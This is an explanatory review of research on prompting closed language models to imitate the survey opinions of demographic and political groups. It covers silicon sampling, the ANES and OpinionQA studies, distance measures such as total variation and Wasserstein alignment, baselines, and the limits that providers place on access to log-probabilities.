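# Prompting closed language models to reproduce the opinions of demographic and political groups

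## Matching a group's opinions with prompts alone

Some researchers use large language models to stand in for survey respondents. They give the model a question from an opinion poll, tell it to answer as a Republican or a woman over 65 would, and compare the result with the answers that real members of the group gave. If the match is good, a pollster can try out a questionnaire in an afternoon, or get a rough first estimate for a group that would cost too much to survey. Researchers disagree about how good the match is. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) attribute some of this disagreement to differences in how teams described the groups, extracted the models' answers and scored them.

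Many of these models are closed. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's computers, and users cannot inspect or change its weights, the numbers set by training. Users send the model text, called a prompt, and get a reply. To make it answer as a given group would, they therefore have to add text to the prompt, which researchers call steering.

### One question under four prompts

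A typical survey question asks how much respondents trust scientists to act in the public interest, and each respondent picks one of four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The model has to match the group's opinion distribution on that question, meaning the share of the group's members who pick each answer.

Pollsters do not get the shares by simply counting. Some people are easier to reach than others, so a survey that reached too few young men counts each young man it did reach for more than one person. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who built the OpinionQA dataset from Pew Research Center polls, write the result as

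D(q) = Σₕ wₕ F(h, q)

where F(h, q) marks the answer that respondent h chose on question q, and wₕ is that respondent's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Here is the question about scientists under the four kinds of prompt that researchers have tried. The wordings and percentages are invented.

| Prompt | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| No group named | None |
| Demographic prompt | "Answer as a 68-year-old white woman in Ohio who finished high school and votes Republican." |
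| Ideological persona | "Answer as a conservative." |
| Few-shot conditioning | "Asked whether scientists should take part in policy debates, 35% of Republicans said yes and 65% said no. Now answer the next question as Republicans would." |

If a demographic prompt works, it is because the training text contained enough writing by and about people with the listed attributes for the model to connect those attributes with opinions. An ideological persona prompt states the outlook directly instead of listing attributes. A few-shot prompt includes answers that the group as a whole, or one of its members, has already given to other questions. Few-shot prompting therefore requires an earlier survey of the group, which rules it out in some of the cases where a simulated survey would be most useful.

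Prompts of each kind can vary. Santurkar and colleagues supplied the same group label in three forms: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short free-text reply about the respondent's own background, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Meister and colleagues told the model to simulate an answer "from a group of Democrats", which refers to many people rather than one. Their few-shot prompts kept that label and added the group's true answer shares on the five most similar questions, so any improvement over the unsteered model is the combined effect of the label and the examples.

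### What a closed interface returns

Every closed interface returns text, and some also return log-probabilities, which let researchers read a model's distribution of answers directly. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each it gives every possible next token a score, the logarithm of that token's probability. If the prompt stops where the answer letter belongs, the scores for A, B, C and D give the relative probabilities of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues got the model's whole distribution on a question from a single request by converting the scores back into probabilities, discarding every continuation that was not an answer, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

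In late 2026 that procedure no longer works on several of the leading closed models. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, users of its chat interface can still request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, though support varies by model. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that requests must leave out log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

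Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference for its Claude models, lists no request parameter for log-probabilities. Anthropic also maintains a compatibility layer for programs written to call OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns an empty field. Because no error appears, a researcher who runs an old OpenAI script on Claude may not immediately notice that the log-probabilities are missing.

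It is harder to establish whether Google still offers log-probabilities for its current models. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, and Google Cloud's reference documentation still defines settings for them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of those models returned scores on two Google interfaces, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, said that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked but suddenly began to produce an error, and one added that 2.5 had stopped too. Google Cloud (2026) had set October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for the Gemini 2.5 models. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, but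 these agree with one another, and it would be risky to plan a study around Gemini's log-probabilities without testing them first.

Without the scores, a user can still get a distribution in two ways. One is to count answers over many runs, either by repeating the same prompt or by running it once for each of many simulated respondents, each with its own profile. The other is to ask the model to write out the percentages, which gives a verbalized distribution. Counting costs more and adds sampling noise. It also depends on the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choice of tokens is, and providers have begun to remove that control too. OpenAI's rule for reasoning models covers temperature as well as log-probabilities, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting.

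This makes experiments from different years hard to compare. A team that wants to repeat the 2023 OpinionQA procedure on GPT-6 Astra has to change both the model and the way it reads the answers, so it cannot tell how much each change contributes to any difference in the score. The effect of changing how answers are read may not be small, since Meister and colleagues found that verbalized distributions came closer to the survey than log-probabilities from the same models did.

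### Post-training

Part of the reason is how developers make chat assistants. In pre-training, they train a model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet. The probabilities the model then gives to different answers bear some relation to how often writers would have continued the text with each one. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies, and on human judgments of which of several replies is better, until it behaves like an assistant.

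People who rate replies reward the better one, so they have no reason to reward a model for picking "a great deal" 40 percent of the time and "not at all" 10 percent of the time. One would expect training on their ratings to concentrate probability on a single answer, and researchers have observed this. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a post-trained GPT-3 model, assigned more than 99 percent probability to approval of Joe Biden when the prompt named no group. That reflects the dominant view of certain groups, not the spread of opinion in the country. Such a model may still have learned a lot about how a group's opinions divide, but its next-token probabilities are a poor measure of it.

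### Two measures of distance

Suppose the group's answers to the question about scientists split 40/30/20/10, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model produces some other split. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the group's share for answer i and qᵢ is the model's. The distance is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to be reassigned to make the two distributions equal. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. Meister and colleagues average this distance over questions and groups.

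A model that puts 100 percent on "a great deal" gets the group's most common answer right. Its differences from the group are 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20, so it scores half of that, 0.60. A uniform guess, with 25 percent on each answer, scores 0.20. By this measure the uniform guess is three times closer to the group, even though it contains no information about the group.

Total variation takes no notice of the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues object to it for that reason. If every respondent said "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" and a model that always said "not at all" would both score 1, although the first is plainly nearer. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which counts how far along the scale the shares have to move. With the answers numbered 1 to N it comes to

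WD(p, q) = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to N − 1

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the cumulative shares, meaning everything up to and including answer k. The largest value it can take is N − 1, when all of one distribution sits at one end of the scale and all of the other at the opposite end. Dividing by that and subtracting from 1 gives the alignment score, which Santurkar and colleagues average over questions:

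alignment = 1 − WD(p, q) / (N − 1)

For the model that always answers "a great deal", 30 percent of the answers have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps. The total distance is 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00/3 = 0.67. The uniform guess has a distance of only 0.50 and scores 0.83.

The table adds more cases. The splits for the whole public and for a model with and without steering are invented, like the group's.

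| What stands in for the group (40/30/20/10) | Split | Total variation (lower is better) | Alignment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first answer | 100/0/0/0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Everything on the second answer | 0/100/0/0 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Uniform guess | 25/25/25/25 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Model, no group named | 70/20/10/0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Same model, group named | 55/30/10/5 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
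| The whole public's answers | 30/30/25/15 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

In the top two rows, which model is better depends on the measure. Putting everything on the second answer is worse by total variation but better by alignment, because that answer is nearer the middle of the scale. Both rankings are valid, since total variation suits questions whose answers have no order, such as which candidate someone will vote for, and alignment suits questions answered on a scale.

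Alignment scores also look better than they are when read as marks out of 1. In this example, the worst possible model for the group puts all its probability on "not at all" and still scores 0.33, while a model that scores 0.80 does worse than guessing.

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals to answer out of the distance used in the alignment score and compare them separately. When the last option listed is a hedge such as "neither", they place it at the middle of the scale instead of the end.

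### Baselines

A distance means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the uniform guess. On the questions in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, the uniform guess averages a total variation of 0.363. This is much worse than the 0.20 in the example, because real groups often lean further to one side. A simulation that always gives the group's most common answer does much worse than the uniform guess, averaging about 0.71 on the same questions, even though it correctly identifies that answer.

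The steering gain is how much the distance from the group's opinions falls when the prompt names the group, compared with asking the same question without naming one. In the table it is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so naming the group halved the error. The gain can also be negative, because a model may react strongly to the word "Republican" and overshoot Republicans' actual opinions. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a change in the output does not establish that the model now represents the group faithfully.

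The whole public's answers are a harder baseline to beat, and a practical one, because anyone with a national poll on the question but no breakdown by group can use the national figures as an estimate for the group. In the example, this estimate has an error of 0.10. Steering halves the model's error and makes it more accurate than a uniform guess, but the steered model is still less accurate than the national poll. A large gain from steering can simply mean that the unsteered model was far from the group's answers.

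The survey also has its own error, because the group's "true" split is estimated from a sample. For a group that divides 40/30/20/10, a simple random sample of 100 members will differ from the real split by about 0.07 in total variation on average, and a sample of 1,000 by about 0.02. Weighting usually makes both somewhat worse. A perfect model checked against the sample of 100 would therefore appear to be off by about 0.07. Averaging over many questions makes this figure more stable but not smaller, because total variation is never negative and errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The problem is worse for narrower groups, which have fewer respondents. Wu and Bodhwani make this point with age, gender and religion, where each attribute added to a group's description reduces the sample further.

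Estimating a model's distribution by counting its repeated answers introduces the same noise. Thirty draws from exactly the right distribution would miss the example group's split by about 0.12 on average. Meister and colleagues had models write out sequences of 30 answers and calculated that this error was 0.115 for their questions. They report it beside the models' scores, which is good practice because readers could otherwise blame the model for error caused by the small number of draws.

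### A person, a group and a pattern

"The model can predict how Republicans answer" might mean that it predicts what a particular Republican will say, that it matches the share of Republicans who choose each answer to a question, or that it reproduces how answers to different questions correlate. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, and improving one can make another worse.

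Suppose the model is told only that a person belongs to the example group. Its best guess for every member is "a great deal", which is right 40 percent of the time, but these guesses together make the group appear unanimous, with a total variation of 0.60. If the model instead draws each person's answer at random from the correct 40/30/20/10 split, the group's distribution is right apart from sampling noise, but the share of individuals whose answer the model gets right falls to 30 percent (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). A study that reports accuracy person by person may therefore rank the same two methods in the opposite order from a study that reports distance between distributions. More information about each person reduces this conflict between the two measures, but would eliminate it only if the model could predict everyone without error.

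A model can also match a group's overall distribution while being wrong about its subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two subgroups of equal size and a question with two answers. In one subgroup 80 percent choose option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two subgroups' distributions still predicts the correct 50/50 split for the combined group, so its total variation is 0 for the whole group but 0.60 for each subgroup.

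Similarly, a model can match a group's answers to each question but miss how those answers are related. Suppose half of a group wants stricter gun laws and half wants higher taxes on the rich, and these are mostly the same people, so that 45 percent want both, 45 percent want neither, and 5 percent want each one alone. A model that treats the two questions as unrelated would put 25 percent in each of the four combinations. Its distance is 0 on each question but 0.40 over the combinations. That is acceptable for someone who needs only the overall percentages for each question, but a political scientist studying whether opinions on guns and taxes are related would conclude from the simulated data that they are not. Percentages that a model writes out one question at a time contain no information about this relationship. To study it, the user has to ask for the combinations directly or simulate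 respondents who each answer the whole questionnaire.

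## GPT-3 and ChatGPT as stand-ins for American voters

The practice began at Brigham Young University, where a team of political scientists and computer scientists used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to imitate American voters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues posted *Out of One, Many* as a preprint in 2022 and published it in *Political Analysis* in February 2023. Most of their human data came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that asks Americans about their politics and how they voted. Two later teams used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Both models are several generations old by late 2026. The results show how the method started and where it first ran into trouble, but a current model may do better or worse.

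### From a survey record to a backstory

This GPT-3 was a plain text predictor without post-training, so Argyle and colleagues did not tell it to act as a voter. They wrote the opening of a first-person document, which they call a backstory, and let the model continue it. To build one, they took the record of a real survey respondent and turned each answer into a short sentence. The template for their first study, printed in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, would treat an invented respondent like this:

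| Answer on record | Sentence in the backstory |
|---|---|
| Liberal | "Ideologically, I describe myself as liberal." |
| Strong Democrat | "Politically, I am a strong Democrat." |
| Hispanic | "Racially, I am hispanic." |
| Woman | "I am female." |
| Earns $40,000 a year | "Financially, I am poor." |
| Aged 45 | "In terms of my age, I am old." |

The template was crude. It described everyone from 40 to 60 as "old" and everyone earning between $15,000 and $50,000 as "poor". If a respondent had skipped a question, the template left out the corresponding sentence.

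For the study of voting, the backstory had ten elements: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the respondent discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. (The 2020 backstories lacked the flag and the state, because the ANES had not yet released them.) The text broke off after "In 2016, I voted for", and Argyle and colleagues read GPT-3's log-probabilities for the next token. Since "Trump", "trump" and "Donald" all name the same man, they added up the probabilities for each candidate and rescaled the totals:

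P(Republican | b) = r / (r + d)

Here b is the backstory, r is the total probability of the tokens that name the Republican candidate, and d is the same total for the Democrat. If GPT-3 assigned a probability of 0.35 to Trump's names, 0.15 to Clinton's, and the rest to other continuations, that simulated respondent had a 0.70 probability of voting for Trump.

Real records also helped with a problem in the training text, whose writers are not a cross-section of the electorate. A model that answers for voters in general will give too much weight to the kinds of people who write most online. Argyle and colleagues took the mix of people from the ANES instead, and relied on the model only for the link between background and vote. They call this silicon sampling:

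P(vote) = Σ_b P(vote | b) × P(b)

Suppose 40 percent of younger people and 60 percent of older people vote Republican, and younger people wrote 80 percent of the training text. The model's overall estimate would be 44 percent. If the survey shows half of voters are young, the corrected estimate is 50 percent. The correction fails if the model gets the 40 and 60 percent figures wrong, so the method depends on how well the model links background to opinion.

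### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues call this quality algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real groups of people. On their account GPT-3 has many biases, each resembling the outlook of some group, and the backstory selects among them. They set four criteria:

1. People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones. Argyle and colleagues call this a social science Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation.
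2. People who see only the answers can work out key facts in the backstory ("backward continuity").
3. The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do ("pattern correspondence").

Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for their criteria and ask instead for repeated support across several datasets, measures and groups, so it is unclear when a model has failed. None of the criteria directly requires the model to match a group's opinion distribution, although the voting study measured that too. Argyle and colleagues claim only that many simulated respondents together will resemble the group, not that GPT-3 can predict a particular person's responses.

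### Word lists and votes

The first study used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Argyle and colleagues wrote backstories for 2,107 of these people, had GPT-3 produce lists for each, and hired 2,873 judges to rate the 7,675 usable lists from both sources. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's. Random guessing among Republican, Democrat and independent would be correct 33 percent of the time. GPT-3's lists therefore contained a good deal of partisan information, though less than the human ones. Asking judges to tell human lists from GPT-3's was a lenient Turing test, because four words give a judge very little evidence.

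The second study compared GPT-3's answers with the votes that ANES respondents reported in three presidential elections. The table includes only votes for the two main parties. With two possible answers, total variation distance is the difference between a party's share of the vote in GPT-3's answers and its share among respondents.

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Total variation | Individual votes that agree |
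|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.013 | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.045 | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.060 | 89% |

The shares are averages of GPT-3's probabilities. For the last column, Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote. GPT-3's predictions matched more individual voters' choices in 2020 than in either earlier election, but its estimate of the overall result was furthest off that year. It slightly overestimated the Democratic vote in 2012 and 2016, and overestimated Trump's vote in 2020.

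GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result. Argyle and colleagues take the 2020 match as a sign that the method may work for events after training. This is weak evidence, because Trump was the Republican candidate again and party loyalty predicted most votes, as it had in 2016.

High agreement can also come from a group that votes almost as one. The paper's supplement reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

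κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side chose each candidate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These are the figures for 2016:

| Respondents | Votes that agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 87% | 0.73 |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 0.95 |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 0.46 |
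| Independents who lean to neither party | 62% | 0.25 |
| Black respondents | 96% | 0.51 |
| Liberals | 95% | 0.25 |

GPT-3 predicted liberals' votes correctly 95 percent of the time, but chance alone would have given about 93 percent, since nearly all of them voted for Clinton. It was much worse at identifying the few who did not. It clearly failed with independents, matching 53 percent of their votes in 2020 with a kappa of 0.02, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but these are the voters a campaign most wants to know about in a close race.

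### Votes without party and ideology

Vote choice is easy to predict from a backstory that states the respondent's party. Nearly all strong Democrats and strong Republicans vote for their party's candidate, so predicting their votes doesn't require a language model. Ideology predicts many of the remaining votes. A fair baseline would assume that every partisan votes for their own party's candidate, but the paper does not report one.

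Argyle and colleagues removed elements from the 2016 backstory to see what each contributed. With no backstory, GPT-3 gave every simulated respondent the same vote and matched the real respondents about as often as chance, so the full prompt improved accuracy a lot. Party was a better predictor than ideology, and no single element accounted for all of the accuracy. State of residence and political interest made the predictions slightly worse. When the team removed both party and ideology, the remaining eight elements together still predicted votes better than any single element.

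That last result suggests that GPT-3 was combining several facts about a person. The size of the effect is uncertain because Argyle and colleagues plot the accuracies as bars without giving numbers. They call the eight remaining elements demographic, but these include churchgoing and feelings about the flag, which both divide Americans along party lines, so the experiment does not show how well GPT-3 could do with age, sex and race alone.

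### Correlations between answers

In the third study, Argyle and colleagues turned the backstory into a mock interview based on the 2016 ANES. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth, then repeated this for each of the twelve questions and all 4,270 respondents. To test whether the answers were related to each other as they are among real people, they measured each relationship with Cramér's V, which is 0 when one answer gives no information about another and 1 when one answer completely determines the other.

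They report a mean difference of 0.026 between the human and GPT-3 values, and call the correspondence "stunning". That average appears to let overestimates cancel underestimates. Across the seventy pairs in the supplement that start from age, churchgoing, political discussion, race, education, gender or ideology, the differences average 0.026 with the signs kept and 0.050 with the signs dropped. Most of the human values are themselves below 0.25. GPT-3 made some relationships far too weak, such as the one between churchgoing and ideology, which has a V of 0.28 among humans but 0.12 when GPT-3 inferred ideology from churchgoing and 0.07 when it inferred churchgoing from ideology. It also produced relationships that barely exist among humans. Churchgoing and talking about politics have a V of 0.01 among humans, but 0.14 in one direction and 0.18 in the other in GPT-3's answers.

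Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about US politics and to plan studies before paying for human respondents. Using GPT-3 for their word-list study cost $29.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University (2024) tested ChatGPT on a harder kind of question, the feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They took the profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and told ChatGPT to adopt each one, with instructions such as "You are a" followed by the person's age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology and party. They asked for ratings of 16 groups and ran every profile 30 times, which gave about 3.6 million answers. The ANES had human ratings for 11 of the groups.

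ChatGPT's averages put the groups in largely the right order, and each fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard, because one standard deviation on this scale is about 20 points. The averages also concealed errors within each party. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, with typical errors of 10 to 20 points. Someone relying on the simulated answers would overestimate how hostile the country is.

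ChatGPT's answers also varied too little, especially in ratings of racial and religious groups. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how relying on its answers could mislead a researcher planning a survey on whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. Based on the human data, she would need 129 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Based on ChatGPT's answers, which exaggerate the change and understate the variation, she would think 16 were enough, and her study would very probably miss the change. Argyle and colleagues had recommended using language models for this kind of planning, among other uses.

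Political scientists usually want to know which characteristics go with which opinions, and here ChatGPT did worst. Bisbee and colleagues fitted a regression to each group's ratings in each year, 22 in all:

rating = α + γC + β·x + λ·(C·x) + ε

C is 1 for a ChatGPT answer and 0 for a human one, and x holds the respondent's characteristics. The coefficients β describe the humans, and λ is how much ChatGPT's coefficients differ from them, so a λ near 0 means the two nearly match. Of the coefficients, 48 percent differed significantly, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign, which is about 15 percent of all coefficients. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48 percent somewhat overstates the practical problem. The changes of sign are more serious, because they would lead a researcher to report, for example, that older people feel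 warmer toward a group when they feel colder. ChatGPT matched the human coefficients best for ideology. Its coefficients for party were roughly right but too strong, and those for the other characteristics were much less accurate.

Bisbee and colleagues then tried a prompt that gave only political characteristics, which did about as well as the full one. When the prompt gave only demographics, errors were much larger on the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but hardly changed on racial groups and the other religious groups. So for politically charged questions, almost all of the benefit came from telling the model the person's politics, much as in the vote study.

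They also ran one simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were close to April's. On June 25 OpenAI updated the model, and by July the relationship had become

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

On this line, a cold rating of 10 in April corresponded to 26.5 in July, and a warm rating of 90 to 86.5, so the same prompt produced noticeably less extreme ratings. OpenAI had not told users what had changed, and it kept the old version available only until September, after which nobody could repeat the original experiment.

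### The case for the defence

The two tests differ in so many ways that the second is not a repeat of the first.

| | Argyle and colleagues, vote study | Bisbee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, a text predictor | ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained assistant |
| Persona | First person, as a text to continue | Second person, as an instruction |
| Question | Which of two candidates | Rating from 0 to 100 for each of 16 groups |
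| Reading the answer | Log-probabilities | Numbers that the model wrote out |

A defender can blame much of this on post-training. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in ways that worked against appraisals of social groups, and that they had to design a prompt to get round this. They repeated parts of the test with GPT-4 and an open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, but both had also been trained to follow instructions, so the thermometer test does not show how a plain text predictor would have done. For this reason, *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, recommends against using post-trained models to simulate opinions.

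The wording of the persona may matter too. People exaggerate polarization when they estimate the views of others, and a prompt that begins "You are" may lead the model to draw on writing that contains such estimates. When Bisbee and colleagues used "I am" instead, the simulated public became less polarized, but the overall error increased.

Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) tested a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), it reproduced the differences between the parties on COVID-19 policy in 84 percent of cases. Because the questions were new, this is better evidence of generalization than results on a familiar subject such as the 2020 vote. However, a model can reproduce the differences between the parties without matching the share of each party that holds a view.

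Argyle and colleagues said that researchers must establish the fidelity of each model on each subject before relying on it. By that rule, ChatGPT's failure on feeling thermometers does not refute GPT-3's success on votes. But the rule is hard to follow, because researchers need human answers on the same subject, and a closed model can change after they have checked it, as the June 2023 update shows.

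### Personas drawn from a group's totals

Silicon sampling needs a record for every respondent, which a pollster does not have before running the survey. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, tried to do without the records and use only the group's overall make-up. Their method has four steps:

1. Find out how the group divides on each of eight attributes: race, gender, age, ideology, party, political interest, churchgoing and whether people discuss politics.
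2. Draw a value for each attribute at random to make up an imaginary respondent.
3. Describe this respondent to the model in the first person and ask the survey question.
4. Repeat until there are enough respondents, and count their answers.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate 5,441 respondents, the same number as in their sample from the 2020 ANES. Of the real respondents, 58.9 percent chose Biden over Trump. Ten runs of random silicon sampling gave Biden between 56.6 and 58.0 percent, with an average of 57.4, and nine of the ten were statistically indistinguishable from the survey. When they used the real respondents' full profiles instead, Biden got 55.6 percent, which differed significantly from the survey.

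Oddly, the made-up respondents matched the survey better than copies of real ones. The method for making them up draws each attribute separately, so it ignores the correlations among party, ideology and race. If 45 percent of a population were Democrats and 35 percent were conservatives, about 16 percent of the made-up respondents would be conservative Democrats, whatever the real share was. The better total probably came from errors that happened to cancel, which suggests that a close match on a two-way national vote is a poor test of whether a model represents voters accurately.

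Sun and colleagues went on to ten policy questions and 23 subgroups, and the match became much worse. They measured it by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. For a sense of scale, a model that predicts an 80/20 split for a group that is evenly divided scores 0.22, and one that predicts 90/10 scores 0.51. On the presidential vote the average was 0.0004. On the policy questions, even the best-matched subgroup, white respondents, averaged 0.25, and Republicans 0.26. Democrats averaged 0.55, independents 0.58 and Black respondents 0.63.

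The divergence depended as much on the subject as on the group. Averaged over the subgroups, it was only 0.08 for income inequality, but between 0.54 and 0.59 for racial diversity, the state of the economy and gender roles. For Black respondents, it was above 1 on those three subjects and on gay marriage, but only 0.08 on gun regulation. GPT-3 had matched the votes of at least 94 percent of Black respondents in every election that Argyle and colleagues tested, so a model can evidently predict a group's votes accurately and still be badly wrong about its members' opinions.

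Verasight, which surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result, ran a newer test in June 2025. Its method, as described in Verasight (2025), is essentially silicon sampling. The firm compared 1,500 human respondents with 1,500 simulated ones on approval of Donald Trump, which party they would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections, and whether cities should pass restrictive zoning laws. It concluded that language models are not accurate replacements for human respondents. According to a summary by the consultancy Olson Zaltman, *The limits of synthetic research data*, the models did better on Trump and the congressional vote, where answers follow party lines, than on zoning.

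## The first OpinionQA steering test

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to cover much more of what pollsters ask about than votes and feeling thermometers. They took 15 polls that Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of Americans who agree to answer surveys. Each poll asked thousands of people roughly 100 multiple-choice questions, and together the polls supplied 1,498 questions on subjects including guns, privacy, health, family life and economic inequality. Pew releases each respondent's answers with demographic details and a survey weight, so the team could calculate opinion distributions for the whole public and for 60 groups, such as Democrats, people over 65 and the widowed.

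The test covered nine closed models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four had been trained only to predict text, like the GPT-3 in the voting study, and five had also been post-trained with human feedback. Newer models have long since replaced all nine, but the test still matters because later researchers reused its questions, prompts and scoring method, including one choice that makes steering look more effective than it is.

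### The models before steering

Without a group in the prompt, no model came close to matching the American public's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues compared the typical gap between a model and the public to the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups resembled the public more than any model did. Because the alignment score is the same in both directions, using the national figures to estimate any one of these groups' opinions would have scored higher than any model did against the nation as a whole.

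Post-training made the models' answers match people's opinions less closely. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored below davinci, an older text predictor, and the post-trained models leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed poorly. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal in general but gave conservative answers on religion, so a user could not fix the problem by making every answer more conservative by the same amount.

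### Three ways to name a group

The steering test used 500 questions on which groups disagree strongly. This choice makes sense because knowing the group doesn't help a model on a question that everyone answers alike. The test covered 22 of the groups, defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. Each prompt named only one group, so it could describe a respondent as a Democrat or as living in the South, but not both. By contrast, the backstories in the voting study listed up to ten facts about a person.

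One of the questions asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". These are the three ways of steering a model toward Democrats on it:

| Prompt | What comes before the gun question |
|---|---|
| QA | Pew's own question about party, with its list of answers and the letter for "Democrat" already filled in |
| BIO | A request for a short description of the respondent's politics, followed by the reply "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat." |
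| PORTRAY | "Answer the following question as if in politics today, you considered yourself a Democrat." |

QA and BIO give the model a questionnaire that a Democrat has started to fill in, a format that suits a text predictor. PORTRAY gives it an instruction, which should suit a post-trained model better.

The team read the log-probabilities of the answer letters after the question. In the paper's illustration, text-davinci-003 gives −0.6 to "a great deal", −0.8 to "a fair amount", −13.4 to "not too much" and −14.8 to "not at all". Converted to probabilities and rescaled, these come to about 55 percent for the first answer, 45 percent for the second and two in a million for the last two combined. If even one Democrat in twenty thinks that easy access to guns matters little, the model's distribution almost entirely omits that view.

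### Keeping the best of three prompts

Santurkar and colleagues define the steerability of model m toward group G as

S(m, G) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q max_c A(D_m(q; c), D_G(q))

Here Q is the set of 500 questions, and c is one of the three prompts for the group. D_m(q; c) is the model's distribution on question q after prompt c, D_G(q) is the group's real distribution, and A is the alignment score on that question. The maximum is inside the sum, so the team compared all three results with the survey separately for each question and kept the closest.

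A user cannot do this. To know which prompt came closest on a question, she needs the group's real answers to it, and if she has those she has no reason to ask the model. The choice also raises the score even when none of the prompts helps. Take four questions with invented alignment scores:

| Question | QA | BIO | PORTRAY | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
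| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

If the unsteered model also averages 0.80, none of these prompts is worth using. The steerability score still shows a gain of 0.06, because it is calculated from the steered model's best of three attempts at each question and the unsteered model's single attempt.

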